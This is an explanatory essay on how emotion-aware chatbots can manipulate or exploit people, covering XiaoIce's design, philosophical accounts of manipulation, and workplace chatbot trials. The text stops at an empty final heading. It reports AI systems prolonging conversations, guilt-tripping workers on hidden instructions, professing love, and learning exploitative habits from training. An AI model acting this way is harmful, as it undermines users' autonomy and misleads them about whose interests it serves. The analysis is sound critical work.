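# How emotion-aware chatbots can manipulate or exploit people, and which ethical principles this violates

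## What emotion-aware chatbots do and how they can be misused

An emotion-aware chatbot, or affective chatbot, infers its users' emotions and uses them to choose its replies. Some are companion chatbots, which people use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. Others answer customers, tutor students or operate in work teams' chat channels. A general assistant such as ChatGPT does the same when it detects that a user is upset and softens its answer, though it isn't marketed as an emotional product.

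The idea of computing that deals with emotion dates from the 1990s, when Picard set out a programme for it in *Affective Computing* (1995), a report from the MIT Media Laboratory. Concern about misuse followed almost at once. Microsoft released the companion chatbot XiaoIce to a mass market in China in 2014, and around 2020 researchers turned to emotion-aware chatbots for work teams. *Towards Design Principles for Trustworthy Affective Chatbots for Virtual Teams* (Benke, 2020) lists addiction, manipulation and threats among the dangers.

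Developers have good reasons to build these systems. In *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, Picard wanted computers to notice and respond to frustration and distress. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) describes uses in therapy, education and customer service, and some hope of reducing loneliness. Teams that work by text can't hear tone of voice or see facial expressions, so a program that notices a quarrel developing could help them.

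Reading or changing someone's emotions is also not wrong in itself. In *Affective Computing: Challenges*, a later reply to critics, Picard points out that if your boss yells at you, you do nothing wrong by noticing the anger and trying to calm it. People play music to cheer up a friend. She concedes that the question gets harder if you detected the anger secretly and changed it for bad purposes, and notes that her 1997 book had already discussed machines that mislead customers or violate privacy norms.

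### From message to reply

XiaoIce is convenient to learn from because its engineers built each step as a separate part and *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the design.

The system takes in a message as text or speech. If the message is spoken, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) also estimates the speaker's age and gender from the voice. The system then fills in what the message leaves out, for instance replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. Other classifiers label the result with a topic, an intention such as greeting or requesting, an opinion, and one of five types of emotion. A tracker stores these labels throughout the conversation to record how the user's mood changes. In one example, a user begins by saying he is nervous because his company wants him to be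 lead singer in a contest. By the eleventh turn, his record shows that his mood has gone from sad and nervous to neutral. It also lists him as a 25-year-old salesman with a quiet, serious personality.

Hand-written rules turn that record into a second one, which specifies the emotional character of the reply. The system then collects up to 400 candidate replies from a database of past conversations and up to 20 from a neural network. It ranks them by how well they fit the two records and XiaoIce's persona, an affectionate 18-year-old girl. A very negative message can trigger a separate comforting routine.

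Today's chatbots mostly run on large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) write in *Affective AI Safety* that the user's emotional state directly shapes these models' replies, without a separate step to infer it. Recognizing what a person feels makes it easier to predict what they will write next, so a model can learn to recognize emotions even if no one set out to teach it.

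Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for the ability to recognize emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and extracted the pattern of internal activity for each emotion. Then they gave it messages that describe a situation without naming a feeling, such as an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment, and the matching patterns became active. When a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, the pattern for "terrified" grew stronger if the dose was dangerous, although the user expressed no fear.

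The model also represented the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. In all eight test conversations, a pattern for "loving" rose just before the model's reply began, whatever the user's mood. Activity at that point predicted the reply's emotional tone better than activity at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persisted through the conversation; the model seems to draw on the earlier text when needed. They state that none of this implies the model feels anything.

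The change has made emotional tailoring harder to inspect and much easier to set up. An engineer at Microsoft could open a user's record and find the label "sad". A language model leaves no such label unless the deployer (the organisation that puts the chatbot to use, such as an employer) asks for one, which takes a line of instructions.

Voice gives chatbots more signals to work with. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes an "Affective Dialog" option that developers can turn on with a single setting, which makes the model try to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's turn-by-turn voice system with one that listens and speaks at the same time. The old system had 150 million weekly users, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT's 'smartest voice model ever' is rolling out to everyone* (2026). *ChatGPT's new voice mode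 will slow down if you tell it to* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the new system acknowledges users while they are still talking. Continuous listening makes pauses and interruptions available as signals, though a given product may not infer emotions from them.

### How often the reading is wrong

When an emotion is rare, even a classifier with high accuracy can be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose 5% of the messages in a chat express distress, and a classifier is right 90% of the time both on those messages and on the rest. Out of 1,000 messages, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 that express distress and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of its 140 alerts, or about 32%, are correct. If 30% of messages expressed distress, 79% of its alerts would be correct, so the same classifier would be far more reliable on a crisis line, where distress is common, than in an office.

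The accuracy of emotion recognition is hard to define. Picard's group fitted one person with four skin sensors for several weeks and told eight emotions apart with 81% accuracy, where guessing would have given 12.5%. She warned against concluding that computers recognise emotions 80% of the time, since the experiment forced a choice among eight categories, unlike everyday life. For written text, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders' labels with the writers' own. Human annotators and language models both fell well short of matching the writers' labels, although the models did better than the humans in nearly every comparison. A chatbot may therefore identify the emotion in a message better than a colleague would and still be wrong.

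The errors also vary by gender and race. Ifländer and colleagues cite studies in which systems were more likely to attribute sadness to women and anger to Black people.

A system that misreads people can still exploit them. A seller who times offers to moments of sadness profits as long as the system's guesses are better than chance, and a wrong guess costs the seller almost nothing. The wrong guess harms the person the system misread, particularly if it is kept on file.

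### What changes in a team chat

In a one-to-one conversation, the user has usually chosen to open the chat, and the system reads only that user's feelings and replies only to that user. A team chatbot combines signals from several members over time to build a picture of each person and of the group. In Benke's design, the chatbot also decides whether to reply in the group channel or by direct message, since platforms like Slack offer both.

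That choice carries risks. Suppose five colleagues are arguing about a launch date and one is growing anxious. If the chatbot posts in their channel that it has detected some anxiety, the other four can probably work out whose, and Benke warns that revealing emotional information in the wrong situation can lead to blame and social pressure. A private message spares the anxious colleague that embarrassment, but nobody else can see it, so the chatbot could tell each of the five something different without any of them finding out.

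The people involved in a workplace system also have different interests. The employer installs the system, a software company builds it, and the team members supply the emotions, but the benefit may go to a manager who never types in the channel. An employee can hardly leave the team's chat the way a user can delete a companion app they dislike. IEEE's *Affective Computing*, a draft from a committee of the engineering association, also recommends that workers deal with one another directly and not always through affective systems, which may filter out useful and unexpected communication.

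### Five forms of misuse

The misuse takes five main forms:

- prolonging use;
- inducing a purchase, a disclosure or a belief;
- exposing a person's emotional data or using it against them;
- steering a group's mood or decision for an undisclosed purpose;
- posing as a being that feels.

Responsibility for misuse may lie with the chatbot's builder, its deployer, a colleague who has access to the system or an outside attacker. Sometimes nobody intends any harm. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of individual replies, and raters tend to reward warmth and agreement. Ifländer and colleagues argue that such training can produce exploitative behaviour that nobody designed. They distinguish this behaviour from deliberate dark patterns, which are design features that lead users to act against their own interests or intentions.

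XiaoIce shows how prolonging use can become a design goal. Its builders measured success in conversation turns per session and reached an average of 23. One component checked for flat replies such as "OK" or "I see" and changed the subject when the user seemed bored, which added half a turn to the average in a month-long test. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues print, the user complains of boredom and says he is going to bed. The chatbot later moves on to a new song, which they explain as a response to signs that he was about to leave. The module that reads emotions did not significantly change session length, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million during three months of testing it, though other causes may well have contributed.

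To discourage padded conversations, the builders averaged the number of turns over one to six months, so a trick that lengthened today's chat but annoyed people would eventually lower the score. The averaging does nothing to discourage tricks that people enjoy. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports a session in China of 7,151 turns, lasting 29 hours and 33 minutes, and treats long sessions as a sign of the chatbot's value to users. They might equally be a sign of compulsion, and a count of turns cannot distinguish the two. The builder who picks the measure is the obvious person to hold responsible, but a training process that rewards engagement can also produce a chatbot that prolongs conversations.

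A chatbot needs a user's trust to induce a purchase or a disclosure. Chavan and colleagues report that people trust a system more, stay with it longer and reveal more personal information when it seems attuned to their emotions. A chatbot that comforts a lonely customer and then mentions the premium subscription uses that trust. The builder may have designed this sequence, or a shop that deploys the chatbot may have written it into the instructions. A fraudster can use the same sequence to get bank details. A chatbot can also reinforce false beliefs without anyone intending it, because a model trained to agree tends to confirm whatever an upset user already suspects. The IEEE committee wants openness about who is meant to benefit whenever an affective system influences behaviour, and the chatbot in the subscription example would not meet that requirement.

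Emotional data are records of what a system has inferred about someone's feelings, whether or not the inference is right. They can be exposed through something as routine as a manager's weekly report on which employees sounded distressed. On the invented figures above, two in three of the underlying alerts would be false, and it is hard to see how an employee could disprove one. People can also use the data to harm others. A colleague with administrator rights could learn which subject upsets a rival, or a thief could threaten to publish a user's confessions. The deployer decides who may read the records, while the builder decides how much the system keeps. XiaoIce, for example, kept profiles of all its active users.

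A deployer can use a chatbot to steer a group without having it lie. Picard's list of unscrupulous uses includes machines that "assuage productive emotional states", that is, calm useful feelings. Suppose engineers are alarmed about a defect, and their employer has told the chatbot to keep spirits up until the launch. It sends the most worried engineer a few calming private messages and posts a cheerful summary for the rest. The group then decides with less alarm than the facts warrant, and no member knows why. A colleague who controls the settings could do the same to win an argument. A chatbot could even influence a group this way by accident. Ifländer and colleagues cite research in which people who dealt with agreeable chatbots became more certain that they were right and less willing to settle conflicts with others, so a chatbot that privately sided with both parties to a dispute would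 probably make the dispute harder to resolve.

Posing as a being that has feelings makes the other four easier. When a new user asked XiaoIce whether it was human, it replied that he would know after chatting more. When he suggested that it was an AI chatbot, it answered, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you". The IEEE committee fears that synthetic emotions will lead people to invest too much time, money and trust. Builders usually write the persona, and deployers may add a name and a face, but a model trained on human writing can also talk about feelings without being prompted to.

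The benefits do not seem to depend on the pretence. Picard describes an exercise coach, built by her student Tim Bickmore, which talked with users about their feelings over a month-long programme and was open about its limited abilities. Users doubted that it really cared, but on both day 7 and day 27 they rated it higher for trust, respect and likeability than a version without the social skills. Honesty is still a limited safeguard. Chavan and colleagues note that people who know they are talking to a machine can become deeply attached to it.

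## When emotional influence becomes manipulation

Suppose a team chatbot infers from Ana's messages that she is anxious about Friday's deadline. It could do any of four things:

- (a) offer her help in a private message;
- (b) tell the team's channel that she seems stressed;
- (c) report her anxiety to her manager without telling her;
- (d) follow an instruction from her employer, which she has never seen, to make her feel guilty so that she accepts overtime.

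Many people would object to everything on this list except the offer of help, but only the guilt message is clearly manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what makes it so, and if small details of the case changed, some of their definitions would still count it as manipulative and others would not.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

Ana's employer has other ways to get her to work late. It could use rational persuasion, giving her reasons such as the overtime rate or what the client will do if the release is late, and leaving her to weigh them. It could coerce her by threatening to fire her, in which case she understands what is going on but has no acceptable alternative. It could deceive her, deliberately causing a false belief, by telling her falsely that everyone else has agreed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google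 DeepMind study, treats deception as a special case of manipulation. The employer could also nudge her by setting up the rota so that she works overtime unless she unticks a box, which changes how the options appear but leaves all of them open.

Nudges are the hardest of these to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate, and reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Defenders of nudging point out that a choice often has to be presented one way or another. By that reasoning, a chatbot has to word its reminder in some tone, so it may as well use the tone that works. The entry counters with the analogy of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other but aren't entitled to shove a rival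 for a job out of the door.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Emotions are one of several weaknesses an influencer can exploit, and doing so counts as manipulation only if the target can't easily see it happening. Someone who sees the influence can allow for it, as she would for a salesman's compliments. The definition fits emotion-aware chatbots well because users see the reply but not the inferred emotion or the instruction behind it.

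The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that a lot of it happens in plain view. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, though she can see what he is doing. Guilt can wear down someone who sees through it, so it isn't very convincing to reply that the father either left her no real choice, which would be coercion, or gave her a bad reason that she was free to reject.

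Klenk also makes a more general objection to Susser and colleagues' claim that manipulation has succeeded only if the target stays unaware of it. On Klenk's reading, this means that a target who spots the trick was never manipulated, so whether an act counts as manipulation depends on how alert the target was. The natural policy would then be to train the public to notice tricks, even though the people who need restraining are the ones playing them.

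In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) gives emotion a much larger role. He describes manipulation as trying to move a person's psychological levers (belief, desire and emotion) away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation, so if a friend has to cancel a picnic, regret is appropriate but anger isn't. They should also draw attention to whatever matters for the decision.

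One of Noggle's examples is close to Ana's case. Jill is afraid that her employer is planning layoffs. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of her job because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Jill's fear may be entirely reasonable, but Jack manipulates her by using it to influence a decision it has nothing to do with. A program that detects anxiety could routinely do the same.

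Noggle judges whether an emotion is fitting by the influencer's own standards. On his view, someone who tries to produce the wrong emotion but sincerely thinks it fits isn't manipulating, just as someone who sincerely says something false isn't lying. He accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is therefore not a manipulator, though the racist may be doing something worse. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which people can manipulate without knowing it. Noggle's account also has difficulty with nagging and peer pressure, which don't obviously give anyone a faulty belief or feeling. In a 2025 revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, he answers that people who give in to such pressure act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake.

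Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person a reason to do so. The influence need not be hidden. An appeal to emotion is not manipulative if the speaker chose it because it brings out a reason. By this definition, a meditation app's notifications are manipulative if its designers would have sent them to keep people using the app even if the notifications gave users no reason to meditate.

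This definition is broad enough to include much ordinary selling and the way parents coax small children. Klenk accepts that because his definition leaves open whether a given case of manipulation is wrong.

### Applying the accounts to Ana

| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence? | Attempt to induce a faulty mental state? | Careless influence? | Other wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Offers help privately | No, if it explains why it is writing | No | No, if the aim is to help her | Monitoring she may not want |
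| (b) Tells the team | No | Only if the aim is to shame her | Only if the aim is to pressure her | Exposure of a private feeling |
| (c) Reports to her manager | No | No | No | Secret monitoring, breach of confidence |
| (d) Makes her feel guilty | Yes | Yes, if the employer thinks she has done nothing wrong | Yes, if the employer chose guilt because it works | Unfair pressure from someone with power over her |

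A chatbot that tells Ana, "You have three tasks due on Friday. Shall I ask Tom to take one?" gives her something to consider. If it also softens its tone because she is anxious, without telling her, she is responding to tailoring she can't see. That makes the message more doubtful if manipulation simply means hidden influence, but by that definition a tactful colleague who waits for the right moment would be a manipulator too. It seems better to require that the hidden influence also exploits a weakness, as Susser and colleagues do when they discuss online manipulation.

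Telling the team or the manager doesn't manipulate Ana, because neither act aims to change what she thinks or does. The report to the manager is secret, but it only passes on information. Both acts are wrong because they take a feeling Ana revealed in one setting and use it in another without asking her, and because the inference may be false. Ifländer and colleagues argue that detecting emotions can itself violate privacy, and that in the long term people start to police their feelings. The report might not be wrong if Ana had agreed to it and it led to a lighter workload.

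Either disclosure can become manipulation if the chatbot's purpose changes. If it posts in the channel so that colleagues' attention will shame Ana into working faster, it is using peer pressure, and both Noggle's and Klenk's definitions could apply. If it first invites her to confide in it and lets her think it won't share her answer, it gets the material for its report by deceiving her.

The guilt message is manipulation on all three accounts, for different reasons. Ana may notice that she feels guilty, and even that the chatbot is exaggerating to make her feel that way, but she doesn't know that her employer told it to. Her employer is trying to make her feel guilt it knows she doesn't deserve. And it chose guilt because guilt gets people to stay late.

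If the employer publishes the instruction, the influence is no longer hidden, even though the messages to Ana are identical. If her manager sincerely believes that she is letting the team down, Noggle's 1996 definition no longer applies. Klenk's definition covers both cases as long as nobody cared whether the guilt showed Ana a reason to stay, so it is probably the most useful of the three for judging chatbots that a deployer has set up to get results. However, it would also cover a cheerful "Nearly there!" sent for the same purpose, so it can be used to identify manipulation but not to judge how bad it is.

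### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues build on a 2024 framework by El-Sayed and colleagues that separates two ways manipulation does harm. Process harm is the attempt to bypass or weaken someone's ability to reason, and by their definition every case of manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that harms them. If Ana ignores the guilt message and goes home, only process harm occurs. If she stays and misses her daughter's birthday, both occur. If she stays and is glad of the money, there is arguably no outcome harm.

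What counts as a wrong depends on whether a rule is about process harm or outcome harm. Suppose a firm sends the guilt message to 1,000 employees, 30 give in, and 10 of those are worse off. The firm has committed 10 wrongs under a rule about outcomes and 1,000 under a rule about process. A rule about outcomes is also hard to apply before a chatbot is released, because testers can see what it writes but not whom it will hurt. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues measure the two harms separately in their experiments. They contrast their approach with the European Union's AI Act, whose ban on manipulative systems depends on significant harm.

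Most people see something wrong with tricking someone, even for that person's own good. They would have no reason to object if manipulation were wrong only because it damages the victim, so their judgement supports the idea of process harm.

It is harder to explain why the process is wrong. Akbulut and colleagues say it fails to respect the target's autonomy in making up her own mind. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so claims that a technology reduces autonomy need experimental evidence. They are right about the evidence, but process harm doesn't require a loss of autonomy. Trying to get round someone's judgement can be disrespectful even if the attempt fails, just as attempted burglary is wrong. Noggle likewise locates the wrong in the attempt itself, which he considers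 an affront to the victim as a rational and moral being.

Neither definition of harm covers the disclosures to the team and the manager, since those needn't involve manipulation. Both also fit poorly with damage that builds up without anyone intending it. Ifländer and colleagues argue that AI safety research lacks a category for such cases because it has concentrated on harms like misinformation, bias and unreliable systems. They propose "affective harm", which covers any effect of an AI system on someone's emotional life that reduces their wellbeing, undermines their emotional autonomy or impairs their ability to manage their feelings, whether or not they recognize it as harm.

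In one type, called affective self-alienation, the system gradually shapes a person's emotional responses until they no longer reflect her own history. For example, if the chatbot sounds slightly disappointed whenever Ana leaves on time at five o'clock, after a year she may feel guilty at that hour every day and mistake the guilt for her own conscience. An auditor would find nothing wrong with any single message, and Ana would see nothing to complain about.

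The point about accumulation is strong, because a test that scores replies one at a time would miss what happened to Ana. But the definition is very broad, since accurate bad news about a project can also set back someone's wellbeing. It is also hard to see how anyone could tell an alienated feeling from one a person has simply picked up, as people do from every job and friendship.

### Manipulation without intent

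Suppose the employer only tells the chatbot to fill the overtime rota, and the chatbot finds by trial and error that making workers feel guilty gets them to accept shifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an algorithm tries out variations of a website and keeps those that raise purchases or engagement. On Noggle's 1996 account, this is not manipulation, because nobody intended to lead anyone astray.

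Even among humans, manipulation doesn't seem to require conscious intent. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan manipulates them without consciously meaning to. Small children manipulate their parents before they can form elaborate plans. Some philosophers describe machines' influence as "manipulation-like", while others trace the manipulation back to a designer who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

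Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable in principle to influence people without manipulating them, because most AI systems couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. Today's language models explain both competently, so the argument no longer works in that form. His question about what an influencer would have done anyway is still useful, and a tester can apply it to a chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot has intentions. The tester could, for example, have the client postpone the release so that Ana has no reason to stay, then check whether the chatbot still tries to make her feel guilty.

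Responsibility is easier to assign than intention. An employer that sets a target and never checks how the chatbot meets it is careless. If it reads the logs and leaves the system running, it is more at fault, because it knows what the chatbot is doing. Chatbots may also make manipulation easier to prove. Noggle doubted that outsiders could often establish it, because they would need to know which emotions the influencer thought were fitting. A written instruction telling a chatbot to make employees feel guilty is better evidence than we usually have of a person's motives.

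### Simulated empathy and appeals to emotion

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife. Véliz (2023) responded in a *Nature* commentary, *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis*, that such systems are "doubly deceptive", because a chatbot that sends a crying-with-laughter emoji isn't laughing and is incapable of the feeling.

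If deception means causing a false belief, it is unclear how this could deceive someone who knows she is talking to a machine. Véliz answers that the emotional reaction is instinctive. People respond to anything that looks like a face, and they pay more for coffee in an honour system when a photograph of eyes hangs nearby. Theatre audiences also weep for characters they know to be invented, and few people think that playing on emotions in drama is wrong, but a play doesn't then ask its audience to do something for it, such as work overtime.

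Ana can also know that the chatbot is software and still be mistaken about whose interests it serves. If it writes "I'm worried about you", she may not believe that it feels worry, but she will probably assume that it is there to help her. When the employer has instructed it to make her feel guilty, that assumption is false and makes the guilt more effective. Véliz wants chatbots to avoid emojis and emotive language, and to be noticeably different from humans. This would weaken the instinctive reaction, but a chatbot that writes in plain prose can conceal its deployer's aims just as well. Telling Ana what the chatbot's instructions are would protect her better than reminding her that it is a machine.

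Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue in *Computer says "No"* that empathetic replies can do harm even when nobody has a hidden aim. People learn what they value from their emotions, which also motivate them to act. If your boss passes over the best candidate because of her gender, your anger helps you recognize the injustice and may get you to write a complaint. A chatbot that soothes anger because anger is unpleasant is what they call an "emotional pacifier".

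Curry and Cercas Curry argue that before soothing or encouraging a feeling, you have to judge whether it fits what it is about, rests on good evidence, is prudent and is morally acceptable. You also have to know the person, since a friend might encourage anger in someone timid and calm it in someone arrogant. A chatbot can't make these judgements, and nobody can hold it accountable when it gets them wrong. They conclude that conversational AI should not regulate people's emotions, though they allow that validating feelings may help in psychotherapy or education.

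This is a real problem for the offer of help, the most innocent item on the list. If Ana's deadline is impossible, soothing her hides the problem, just as soothing the engineers hid the defect that alarmed them. The argument that chatbots can't reliably tell what people feel has weakened since 2022, because language models' readings of a text now match the writer's own account of their emotions better than other people's readings do. The ban is also broader than the argument supports, since a flat reply to a distressed person affects her too, and human friends also have to guess what she feels. A chatbot could ask Ana what is wrong with the schedule before trying to reassure her.

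If emotions carry information, appealing to them can be rational. Noggle doesn't count a vivid description of starving children as manipulation when it aims to give their suffering the weight it deserves. But not every emotional appeal is legitimate, because the facts may not support the emotion. Telling Ana "If we miss Friday, Tom will spend the weekend fixing this alone" may be a fair appeal to her concern for a colleague, provided it is true. If the team is short-staffed because the employer refused to hire anyone, making Ana feel guilty about it blames the wrong person.

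### Benefit and consent

Suppose the secret instruction is to make Ana feel guilty about never taking a holiday, so that she finally rests. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) judge whether such an influence is manipulation separately from whether it is wrong. A hidden aim can be prosocial or harmful, and the harmful aims they list include putting productivity above well-being. They also consider how vulnerable the person is, whether she can reverse what she was steered into, and how much power the other side has over her.

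Manipulation can do enough good to be justified and still be partly wrong. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Irving manipulates Tonya to stop her from going back to an abusive partner. It seems plausible that he is right to do so, but that an honest way would have been better. Noggle similarly allows that manipulating people for their own good may be permissible when nothing else would work. That excuse rarely applies to a workplace chatbot, because it could tell Ana how many days of leave she has left.

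Consent given after the influence counts for little. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, so Ana's agreement to work overtime can't show that making her feel guilty was acceptable. Consent given beforehand is different. If Ana asks a chatbot to nag her until she finishes her thesis, she knows about the influence, chose its purpose, and can switch it off.

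Few employees are in that position. Ana wouldn't learn about the guilt messages from a contract clause saying that the chatbot "supports wellbeing and productivity", and refusing to sign might cost her the job. Her consent would count for little unless it covered the particular tactic and its purpose, and she could refuse without penalty. Even then, it would only remove the secrecy, and guilt can work on people who recognize the tactic, as it did on the daughter who cancelled her trip.

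## Trials of emotion-aware chatbots in work teams

Researchers have tested emotion-aware chatbots in small teams since 2019, nearly always to find out whether the chatbots help. In no known trial did a chatbot deliberately manipulate a team's emotions. The trials are still relevant to misuse because several measured trust or behaviour, and a manipulator would need team members to trust the chatbot and act on its messages.

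### Prototypes from before 2025

The early prototypes were far weaker than today's chatbots. They scored words as positive or negative, sent lines that researchers had written beforehand, and in one case relied on a hidden person typing. Their small effects are therefore a poor guide to what a current system could do. The findings on how people react to having their feelings read probably apply better to current systems.

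In *GremoBot*, Peng, Kim and Ma (2019) built a chatbot to keep a group's mood positive in the workplace messaging program Slack. One commercial service scored each message from 0 to 1, with 1 the most positive, and another detected tones such as joy or confidence. GremoBot averaged the scores over 90 seconds. It stepped in when nobody had written for 30 to 42 seconds, depending on the task, when the average fell below 0.33, or when three of the last ten messages were negative. It then described the situation in positive terms, showed a graph of the group's emotion and added a tip.

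Nine teams of three graduate students used the chatbot in three 15-minute tasks: choosing and ranking items for survival in a desert, inventing activities to support environmental sustainability, and debating how to promote an online computer business. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average ratings of its usefulness were no higher than the midpoint, ranging across tasks from 3.3 to 4.0 for noticing negative emotion and from 3.7 to 4.0 for chatting more positively. It annoyed them most in the survival task (4.0) and least in the creative one (3.0). No team worked without the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether it changed anyone's mood.

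In interviews, one participant reported feeling happier and more relaxed when the line on the graph went up. Another noticed that the group's tone was joyful and felt he could use some joyful emoji. A third typed faster when the line fell. All three were reacting to the program's estimate of the group's mood, which could be wrong. A member of another team said the graph showed their mood falling when they didn't think it was. If people adjust their behaviour to the line, whoever controls it has some influence over them, whether or not it is accurate.

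GremoBot also shows how well-meaning designers can be careless about the truth. Its designers took a long silence as a possible sign that the team was stuck, yet one of the messages they wrote for silences was "The group has been making nice progress in the past few minutes". The program had no measure of progress, so it couldn't tell whether the team had earned this praise. By Klenk's definition, sending it for its effect looks like a mild case of manipulation.

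How much such cheerfulness matters depends on the task. GremoBot stepped in 55 times because of a negative mood, 33 of them during the survival task. One participant objected that the chatbot should tolerate more negative words in that task, since a group has to examine bad outcomes to decide well.

For *Chatbot-based Emotion Management for Distributed Teams*, Benke, Knierim and Maedche (2020) held three workshops in which other people helped design the chatbot. The workshops produced 153 sketches, from which the researchers developed three designs. Twenty-seven participants then tried them in what the researchers' institute in Karlsruhe calls a laboratory group experiment (IISM, 2021). The participants became more aware of emotions and communicated more efficiently. They also reported that the chatbots helped them regulate their emotions and reach compromises, but they felt a loss of control.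 Benke adds in the design paper that the prototypes made some people feel under surveillance, and that such drawbacks reduced trust.

More compromise helps a team that is quarrelling over a rota, but if only one member has spotted a defect, the team would do better to accept her view. An exploratory trial with 27 people can't show whether the extra compromise helped, and a deployer who wanted agreement for its own sake would be happy either way.

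Nguyen and Laly (2022) gave Slack teams a dashboard of sentiments and emotions instead of a chatbot, because earlier participants had found chatbots intrusive. A dashboard interrupts people less, but it still has to analyse their messages.

### ELSA and the hidden typist

*Working with ELSA* (Hofeditz, Harbring and colleagues, 2022) compared ELSA, an "emotional support agent", with TaskBot, which helped only with the task. The 96 participants met on Zoom in teams of three to five, then worked on the desert survival task. Each participant consulted one of the two agents individually on Slack. ELSA had a profile picture, made small talk, used smileys and paused before answering. It also gave feedback on the team's progress and asked participants for their impressions of their teammates.

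The researchers told participants that ELSA was automated, but an experimenter was typing its replies. TaskBot was automated and ran on Google's Dialogflow software. ELSA was warmer than TaskBot and also had a human's command of language, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. ELSA also couldn't recognize a user's mood in real time, so the experiment tested emotional support more than emotion recognition.

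| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | ELSA | TaskBot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | 5.12 | 4.36 | .001 |
| How human the agent seemed | 3.10 | 2.26 | .006 |
| Sense of the agent's social presence | 4.62 | 2.38 | below .001 |
| Trust among teammates | 4.85 | 4.35 | .051 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of agent had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. By that standard, ELSA did not raise trust among teammates. Hofeditz and colleagues state in the paper's subtitle that it does, but they base this on a correlation. Among the 47 people who used ELSA, those who trusted it more also trusted their teammates more and felt the team was more cohesive. But some people are more trusting than others, which would produce the same correlation even if the chatbot had no effect.

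The evidence is firmer that people trusted ELSA itself. Thirty-one of its 47 users wanted such an agent at work, whereas 31 of TaskBot's 49 users did not. In the experiment, a friendly agent asked people privately about their teammates while a person they didn't know about read the answers. This harmed nobody in the laboratory, but a manager could misuse the same arrangement, and users' trust would make it more effective.

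### Benke's design principles

Benke treats distrust of emotion-aware chatbots as a design problem. The 2020 paper derives requirements from difficulties that teams face, then bases four design principles on them. The chatbot should detect emotional signals in real time without disturbing the conversation, and track them over time, because a single message means little out of context. It should support both individuals and the team without harming anyone. It should have human-like and persuasive features. It should offer explanations and control.

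The last principle responds to the dangers of addiction, manipulation and threats. Benke thinks a system that knows someone's current feelings could get her addicted by responding with empathy, and could even change her behaviour and personality. It could also expose her vulnerabilities, and the social pressure that follows a disclosure to the team could cause psychological harm. Benke bases these predictions partly on earlier literature. The prototypes made people feel watched and less in control, but nobody reported addiction or threats.

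To address these dangers, Benke added explanations and an off switch to a prototype chatbot in a Slack-like chat. Users could get an explanation by pressing a button or asking the chatbot. Benke also suggests letting team members change the timing or content of the chatbot's interventions.

The principle about human-like and persuasive features is in tension with leaving people in charge of the chatbot's influence. It recommends facial expressions, humour, social roles and a suitable style of language, on the grounds that these make people accept the chatbot and strengthen its effect. People respond to such cues without much thought. The two aims don't flatly contradict each other, since a team can know that the chatbot jokes when a discussion gets tense and still enjoy the joke. But the team gets the explanation only after the joke, and only if someone presses the button.

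The demand for unobtrusive sensing causes a similar problem, since people easily forget about a program that never interrupts them. An explanation button might stop the influence from being hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense, depending on what the explanation includes. If Ana presses the button and reads "You seemed stressed", she learns why the chatbot wrote to her at that moment, but not that her employer told it to make her feel guilty.

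An off switch is also more complicated in a team than in a companion app. If Ana turns the chatbot off for herself, it may still analyse what her colleagues write about her. If her manager can see who has turned it off, he learns something about her from that choice. Benke's paper does not settle who in the team should control the switch.

### Does more trust protect users?

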